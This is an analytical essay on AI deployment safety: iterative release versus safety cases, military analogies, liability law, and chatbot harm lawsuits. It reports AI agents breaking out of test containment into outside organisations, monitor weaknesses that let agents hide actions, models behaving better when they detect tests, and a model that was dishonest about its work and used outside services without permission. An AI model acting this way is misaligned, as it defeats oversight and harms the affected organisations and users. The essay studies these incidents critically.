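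The philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects the phrase to the point at which AI systems could take power from humanity if they tried, and asks whether people have to reach that point at all. He thinks they might be able to avoid ever putting a single system in that position. This would be harder to avoid with many capable systems spread through the economy, which might succeed together even if none could succeed alone. Like the isolation in a bomb, Carlsmith's approach aims to make a failure survivable instead of relying on the system never to fail.

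Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi about OpenAI's 2025 account of its safety philosophy, takes a milder position. He supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, especially when a company can still withdraw the models. But he expects some new models to bring "phase changes", after which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He fears that safeguards will fail just as failures become more dangerous, because the same gain in ability may cause both. For example, a model that becomes good at breaking into computers may also become good at escaping the computer its developers test it on.

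He also thinks developers who wait for visible harm will respond too late, because AI is improving exponentially. If a danger doubles every four months and a response takes a year, the danger will be eight times as large by the time the response is ready. In his view, iterative deployment is worth doing only if developers use it partly to learn when to stop.

OpenAI replies that progress is continuous, so developers can still learn from each model about the next. The company could restrict access to a risky model or release only something the model had made, such as a piece of software. It also relies on several layers of protection, so that a serious accident would happen only if all of them failed.

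*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives five criteria for risks that OpenAI should prepare for in advance rather than learn about from use. Two of them are that the risk must be measurable and that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards would make warnings harder to notice, but the framework put these abilities in a separate research category because they did not yet meet all the criteria.

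Both sides accept that some harm would be too great to learn from. OpenAI's argument holds only if dangerous behaviour first appears in a milder form, early enough for engineers to correct it. Continuous progress doesn't guarantee this. The Patriot's clock error also grew steadily, yet the system lost track of Scuds only after the error had passed a limit.

The critics' argument depends on the premise that something important about the safeguards or the model's behaviour changes near the dangerous threshold, and that earlier models don't reveal the change. The existence of a threshold isn't enough, because if safeguards that work just below it also work just above it, developers can still practise on weaker models.

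Some evidence supports OpenAI's premise. The company replayed old conversations to forecast the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour in its next models, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also served as a warning, because it was serious enough to change OpenAI's practices but left people still able to change them.

Other evidence favours the critics. That attack showed that OpenAI's containment had not kept up with its models' abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Restricting access will not solve this if a model can do harm before it has any customers. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, earlier models are an even weaker guide to later ones, because test results then don't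 show developers how the model will behave when a failure would matter.

None of this evidence comes from a system that could do irreversible harm on the scale the critics fear. Developers therefore have to decide how cautious to be before they can find out which premise is right.

### Training pauses and a shelved release

In 2026 OpenAI began to treat training itself as dangerous. After the Hugging Face attack, it immediately paused the use of frontier models on its research computers for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it was also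 slowing down because of early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. By then it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

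OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a serious security breach, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the work. An hour is much faster than the four days OpenAI needed to find and remove GPT-4o's flattery, but it may be too slow to stop an automated attack on a computer network, so the barriers around the model still have to hold in the meantime.

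They failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. This is close to system safety, since engineers were looking for ways out before a model used them. But a more capable model may find flaws that those agents missed.

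Outside reviewers had also found weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, described several from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

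During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services even when that might be unsafe.

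Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This is partly fair, since companies often cancel disappointing products. OpenAI had also promised after the GPT-4o episode to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and here it did so. The regression still counts against the continuity argument, because a good record for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to the next version. OpenAI found the regression by testing the new model, and hopes to train the same underlying model further.

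### Safety cases before training

On the day the *Journal* reported the cancellation, OpenAI proposed a check at an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that AI companies use them in both developing and deploying models.

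A safety case, unlike a test report, has to explain why the results justify going ahead. For a training run, the developer might claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the laboratory because it is unlikely to attempt an attack, its restricted environment would contain one, and monitors would stop it. If each of these protections fails once in 100 times and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If a model that defeats one protection can usually defeat the others, the risk is much closer to one in 100. A reviewer should therefore examine most closely the claim that the protections fail independently.

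OpenAI's guidelines address each of these protections, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend that developers avoid rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes, and that they repeatedly attack their own containment to find gaps. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

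The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Critics of its 2025 document could make the same point. If new complexity emerges at each level, a safety case for one model can't simply carry over to the next.

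By November OpenAI had extended the reviews beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust the model's alignment. Alignment matters more as the model gains wider access. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

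Outsiders now see more of this process. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to some of the company's source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

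### Anthropic's delay and proposed capability limits

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model, though no incident had prompted it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first part, published in September, had argued for embedded evaluators, coordination among companies and governments, and international cooperation. The delay will last at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

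The work was due to begin in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by then, but he still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company has about half as long to learn from one level of ability before reaching the next, so a delay of a few weeks may restore only some of the lost time.

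Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. He also wants mandatory outside testing, with authorities able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk. The waiting period addresses a danger that iterative deployment handles badly, because a model that helps build its successor leaves people less time to learn from its mistakes.

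Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before a model crossed each limit. Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

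The proposal is closer to the idea of learning when to stop than OpenAI's 2025 document was, but it doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores on its measure, perplexity, are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach a limit.

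### Gates and fixes

OpenAI still uses iterative deployment. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, between its two training pauses, and GPT-6 Cyber in November. But in a September post on AI policy, it wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". This emphasis differs from that of its 2025 document, which listed putting the benefits of AI into people's hands as one aim of deployment.

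The August and September pauses were largely fly-fix-fly applied to training. After something went wrong, OpenAI stopped, corrected the faults it had found, and resumed. Safety cases and stage reviews are closer to the Air Force's approach to Minuteman, because developers have to look for hazards before the next stage begins. Anthropic's delay was also closer to that approach, since the company was trying to meet a higher standard before anything had gone wrong with the new model.

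A gate also needs a stated standard of evidence. OpenAI has described what a safety case for training should cover, but its guidelines are provisional, and it is still working on a framework to turn them into rules. It also decides for itself whether a model may move to the next stage. Minuteman's contractor, by contrast, had to run a safety programme because the Air Force had written it into the contract. Amodei's proposed law would give outside authorities a stronger power over frontier models, but for now OpenAI and Anthropic can change their own rules.

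## Who bears the risk of an untested release

When developers field a system before finding its faults, operators, users and third parties bear the risk of the failures that reveal those faults. Operators run the system as part of their job, as a Patriot crew does. Users choose it for their own purposes, as most people do when they open ChatGPT. Third parties neither make nor use the system, but it can still hurt them.

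A developer learns much the same from a failure whoever suffers it, but it may lose less when the failure harms other people. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $1 million and prevent failures that would cost other people $5 million. A developer that expects to compensate them in full will run the test. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, testing would save it just $500,000, so it does better financially to release now. Boehm's formula for how long to test counts only the producer's losses, so it omits any damage the producer doesn't pay for. Conscience, reputation and the law may lead a developer to take more of that damage into account.

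| Person exposed | Who gains from the release | Does anyone warn them? | Can they refuse? | Who bears the loss if nobody else agrees or is forced to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier given untested software | The army, the contractor and sometimes the soldier | Sometimes | No | The soldier, with help from government benefits |
| A civilian near an untested weapon | The army that fires it, and the people it protects | Rarely | Only by leaving | The civilian |
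| A chatbot user | The company and most users | In general terms | Yes, unless they have come to depend on it | The user |
| A company whose systems a model enters | The developer | No | No | The company and the people whose data it holds |

### Engineering as social experimentation

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983) describes engineering as a form of social experimentation. Engineers know only part of what a new technology will do and learn the rest from what happens to the people around it. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that those people, like the subjects of a medical trial, should give informed consent.

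Often nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect. One proposed substitute for individual consent requires the developer to widely publish, in understandable language, the information a rational person would need. A group that represents people with similar interests and exposure to the risk then consents on behalf of those affected.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, doubts that consent can settle whether people may be exposed to a new technology's risks. A patient who refuses to join a drug trial affects mainly his own treatment. The danger of an explosion at a chemical plant is collective, so if every neighbour had to consent, any one of them could veto the plant, however much the others would gain. Martin and Schinzinger don't make clear whether their representative group has to be unanimous. If it does,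 any member could still veto the plant, and if a majority is enough, the outvoted members haven't consented. The information a rational person would need to decide may also not exist yet, because the technology is new.

Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions in place of consent. He based them on four principles of medical ethics and three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American "Common Rule".

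| Principle | What the people introducing a technology should do |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor the results; be able and willing to stop; contain the risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible enough to change course; avoid undermining society's resilience |
| Do good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for each part of the experiment |
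| Respect autonomy | Inform the people exposed; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let those people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them more or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; keep harm reversible, or compensate for it |

In van de Poel's conditions, democratic approval replaces individual consent. Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own benefit, he adds the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, along with the conditions on justice. He intends each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist.

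That makes the framework hard to fail, because a developer can nearly always claim a stronger reason. It still helps show which protections matter more when others are missing. If people can't refuse, the case for testing first and compensating them is stronger. The condition about other ways to learn also settles some cases regardless of consent. A sailor on shore could have found the fault in the John S. McCain's touch screen in an afternoon, so learning about it at sea would have been wrong even if the whole crew had agreed.

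A release can also expose people to risk without being much of an experiment. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of articles on the subject, reports the philosopher Peter Kroes's argument that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning once a technology is part of society. Developers can at least keep records, which the military services did not reliably do for the F-35's resets.

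People who favour early release can reasonably reply that nobody can consent individually to every new technology, and that withholding one also harms people. Suppose a new system for warning of drone attacks would save 20 people a month, but an undiscovered fault in it would kill two a month. Delaying release for a six-month test that found the fault would lead to 108 more deaths over those six months than releasing the system immediately.

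But developers rarely know either number in advance, so van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefits, not a favourable ratio of benefits to risks. The reply also justifies releasing the system, but not leaving the two victims unwarned or their families uncompensated. If the benefits are ten times the harm, the people who receive those benefits can afford to compensate the families.

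The developer may receive only a small part of the benefits, so if it had to pay for all of the harm, it might hold back a system that would have saved lives. This is probably the best argument for limiting developers' liability, and it also supports public compensation funds.

### Soldiers and the companies that supply them

A soldier can't withdraw from the experiment. People who enlist accept danger from the enemy and some danger from their own equipment, but they don't agree to faults that a week of testing would have found. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to civilian employees, who seldom choose their employer's software but, unlike soldiers, can resign.

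Martin and Schinzinger's substitute for consent fits armed forces fairly well. On the Pentagon's software pathway, military units help decide whether to accept new software. If the people who decide will also depend on it in combat, their decision is close to consent by a group with the same exposure to risk. Congress plays a similar part for major weapons, though its members don't share the risk of using them. In both cases, meaningful consent depends on knowing the risks. The Patriot crews in Iraq didn't know that testers had seen their system mistake an aircraft for a missile, so neither they nor anyone speaking for them could have weighed that risk.

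A soldier injured by the software usually can't sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally allows people to sue the United States for negligence as they would a private person. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court added an exception, not found in the statute, for injuries "incident to" military service.

Courts have applied the exception far from any battlefield. In April 2021 a government employee distracted by her phone turned her van in front of Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck, who was off duty and riding his motorcycle home for lunch. He died at the scene, and she pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. The lower courts dismissed his widow's suit under *Feres*, and in *Beck v. United States* (Supreme Court of the United States, 2025) the justices declined to hear the widow's appeal.

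Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that *Feres* was hard to justify, but voted to leave it for Congress to change. Congress had considered changing it several times, but in 2019 it instead approved payments for some cases of military medical malpractice. Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to hear Beck's case. He had written in an earlier dissent that the Court had never coherently justified the exception (Thomas, 2025).

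The Court has settled on three justifications for *Feres*: the special federal relationship between the government and its forces, the disability and death benefits already available to service members, and the danger that judges would interfere with military discipline. The concern about discipline is stronger in a case about software used on a mission than in one about a van, because a court might have to decide whether a commander should have relied on an unfinished system. A soldier hurt by untested software would therefore have a weaker argument against *Feres* than Beck's widow did, although he had less choice about the risk.

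Unlike in a lawsuit, a family doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless to receive benefits. But because families receive benefits whether or not officials were careless, the benefits give officials little extra incentive to test.

The soldier may be able to sue the manufacturer instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot blamed his drowning on an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The rule protects the government's decisions about design, since contractors would otherwise charge the government more to cover lawsuits.

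In April 2026 the Court refused to extend this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (Supreme Court of the United States, 2026). The case arose from a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan that killed five people and wounded 17. The bomber worked under the contractor Fluor, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as instructed. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued the company. The justices ruled six to three that federal law didn't block his suit, because *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct in question.

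*Hencely* was about supervising workers, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat software. But its reasoning could matter for systems the Pentagon fields early. The Marines could approve a drawing of a hatch, but when users and developers work out a system's requirements as they go, there may be no precise specification for the behaviour that injures someone. When the Pentagon installs a commercial model within 30 days of its release, officials may not have specified its behaviour at all. A supplier in that position would probably find it harder to argue that the government chose the design.

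Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that suits like Hencely's would require courts to examine how the military had weighed risks in a war zone, and could discourage companies from taking such work. A company that fears lawsuits might refuse to supply an unfinished jammer that troops urgently need. Congress could settle the matter with a statute, and it has already shielded contractors from lawsuits over atomic weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options that range from protecting contractors even when they break their contracts to removing the protection.

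### Civilians near a weapon

A civilian near an untested weapon usually has no warning, no say in its use and no way to avoid the risk except by leaving home. Some civilians benefit from early fielding, as in Ukraine, where the same drones that might go astray also help keep an invading army away. Others bear the risk without any benefit, as did the passengers on the airliner shot down by the Aegis-equipped USS Vincennes.

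Compensation can also be slow to arrive. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, more than seven years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians killed, or about $250,000 per person. A family suing on its own would have faced the Tort Claims Act's exception for the military's combatant activities in wartime. After *Hencely*, a family might have a better chance against a contractor, but only if the contractor had departed from its instructions.

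Because armies can't ask these civilians for consent, they have to rely on van de Poel's conditions about preventing harm. Boeing's engineers applied these conditions on a small scale when they moved a drone's flight path away from farm workers. An army can likewise try a new weapon on an empty range before using it near a town. When it can't wait, it can first use the weapon where few civilians live, with a person able to stop it.

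### The Raine case

Users seem to have the strongest claim to have consented to the risk, since nobody orders them to open a chatbot, but the lawsuits against OpenAI give some reason to doubt that they did.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot validated and encouraged his plans and helped with them, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), an announcement by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing them. The flattering version of GPT-4o can't have caused his death, because OpenAI released it later in April, after he died.

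The Raines are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an argument that OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use that ability in conversations about self-harm. If that is right, the complaint concerns a known risk and an available safeguard, and OpenAI didn't need real users to discover either. The day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve.

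OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argued Raine had broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act". The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check whether either side has quoted them fairly.

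The evidence about causation may turn out to favour OpenAI, but its argument from the terms of service is weaker. It listed "unforeseeable use" among its defences, yet a company that prohibits questions about suicide has foreseen that people will ask them. Terms of service are a poor substitute for informed consent because they tell users not to rely on the answers, but not how the model is likely to respond to someone in a crisis. A 16-year-old is also one of the vulnerable people whom van de Poel would exclude or give extra protection. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for comfort may find it hard to stop using it, even though they can close the window at any time.

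In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 560,000 people.

These figures measure distress among users but don't show how much of it ChatGPT caused, prevented or made worse. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received good advice. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The clinicians who judged answers for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so what counts as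 acceptable is uncertain. Because the test used deliberately hard conversations, the remaining 9 percent doesn't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

The lawsuit served as a late failure report. Thubron writes that it led OpenAI to make several changes, including stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but that the company relaxed some of its mental health restrictions a month later. The changes came more than four months after Raine's death.

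No trial is close, and the litigation could take years. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' suit with others so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. The order (Superior Court of California, 2026) includes suits from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that they were on hold until the court assigned a trial judge. By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

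Some of the claims come from, or on behalf of, people who weren't using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state case concerns whether the chatbot contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. Daily Journal (2026) reported in April that a federal judge had refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead.

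Another woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that he couldn't have produced so many documents so quickly without the model. A judge then ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

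No court has yet established what part ChatGPT played in these events. But if it did contribute, OpenAI can't answer the two women's claims by saying the women broke its terms of service, because the claims concern what other people did with the product. Neither woman could have protected herself by closing her own account.

### Organisations that models broke into

In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore spent at least four days dealing with an intruder without knowing that it came from a test. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

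Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems.

In a third case, an AI system gained access in June 2026 to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company responsible learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access. Even if nobody misused any records, Australian officials spent those weeks unable to check the portal for damage or decide whether to warn patients.

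These cases are more failures of containment than of consent. The developers meant to keep the models contained and weren't trying to experiment on Hugging Face or Medicare, just as a laboratory that leaks a virus isn't trying to experiment on the town. Van de Poel's conditions about containment, monitoring and responsibility therefore matter most, along with compensation for the clean-up.

The developer should also promptly notify any organisation affected by an intrusion, so that it can change its passwords, look for missing data and warn its customers. If the developer waits until it has finished its own investigation, it reduces the chance of a false alarm but makes the victim bear the risk of the delay. The developer could instead send an early warning and correct it later, as doctors do when they tell a patient to stop taking a drug before they are sure it caused the symptoms.

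The organisations also received no benefit beyond what the public received. OpenAI learned where its containment was weak and later paused training to repair it, which may protect other companies, while Hugging Face had to investigate an attack on itself. A developer that believes such lessons are valuable has a good reason to pay for the investigation, whether or not a court would order it to.

### European tests with consent

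The European Union's AI Act sets out rules close to those of a medical trial for testing "high-risk" AI systems in real conditions before release. These systems include software that screens job applicants. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act's text as amended in July by the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the Act.

Under Article 60, a developer must give a national authority a plan for the test and obtain its approval. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six. The developer must protect subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.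 The developer is liable under ordinary law for any damage.

The subjects must be told the test's purpose, its length and how to have a decision reversed before they give informed consent, and there must be a dated record of that consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and they can ask the developer to delete their data. The police don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must have no negative effect on the subjects.

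Taylor Wessing, another law firm, explains that before the Omnibus this route covered systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose. It now also covers AI in some regulated products, such as toys and lifts. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* (2026) separately lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. It keeps the rules on consent, withdrawal and liability but omits the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible, perhaps because a car's failure to brake cannot be reversed. The new rules began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026).

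EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complains that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on real-world testing. For cars, the missing condition is a loss because the people who most need it may not be subjects, whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. A passenger in an experimental car would have to consent, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it probably wouldn't.

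These rules do little for any of the four people in the first table. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't protect the soldier or the civilian near a weapon. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, and the testing rules apply only before release anyway. Hugging Face wasn't a participant in OpenAI's test.

The rules may give developers a reason to skip the trial. A company that tests a recruitment system on 100 applicants needs consent from each of them, but it needs no such consent to release the system. The Act addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to meet strict safety requirements before release. But the Omnibus postponed most of those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported, so until then releasing such a system may be easier than testing it carefully.

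### Updates and unknowable defects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which updates product liability law for software, gives more help to people injured after a release and doesn't require them to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Models on sale before then generally remain under the 1985 law.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But if a court finds that this is excessively difficult for technical reasons, and either point seems likely, it must presume that point unless the company shows otherwise. Companies can also be required to disclose evidence,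 which may matter more than any other part of the directive to an injured person who can't see inside a model.

Several of its rules affect companies that learn from use. A manufacturer usually isn't liable for a defect that probably appeared after it sold the product, but that defence no longer applies to software it still controls. It can be liable if an update introduces the fault or if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. An AI company that changes its model every few weeks therefore can't escape liability by showing that the original version was safe. But a product doesn't count as defective merely because a better version followed, so companies can improve a model without admitting that the previous one was dangerous.

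A company also can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so an argument like OpenAI's about misuse could still lower the amount. But the court can't reduce it on the grounds that someone else was also partly responsible. This would help a person in the position of the woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o against her, if she could show a defect and an injury that the directive covers.

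The directive would do little for Hugging Face. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and the directive doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company also isn't liable if it shows that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may be true of a model still under test. An organisation that such a model breaks into has to rely on ordinary national law, such as the law of negligence.

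The directive also exempts a company from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it released the product or while the product was under its control. This *development risk defence* could appeal to AI companies that say only real use can reveal some of their models' faults.

The defence may protect companies less than they hope. The test is whether science could have discovered the fault, not whether the company looked for it in the time it allowed itself. OpenAI couldn't have used the defence for GPT-4o's flattery, for example, since researchers were already studying the problem. Reports after release also weaken the defence. If a company controls its model for a year after release and learns of a fault in the first month, it can't call the fault undiscoverable for the remaining eleven months.

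Member states can decide whether the company has to compensate the first people hurt by a fault that nobody could have found. In August 2026, Inside Privacy reported what ten countries had chosen in their new or draft laws. Finland's draft would make the company pay. Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had kept the defence, some with exceptions for particular industries, so in those countries the injured person would usually bear the loss.
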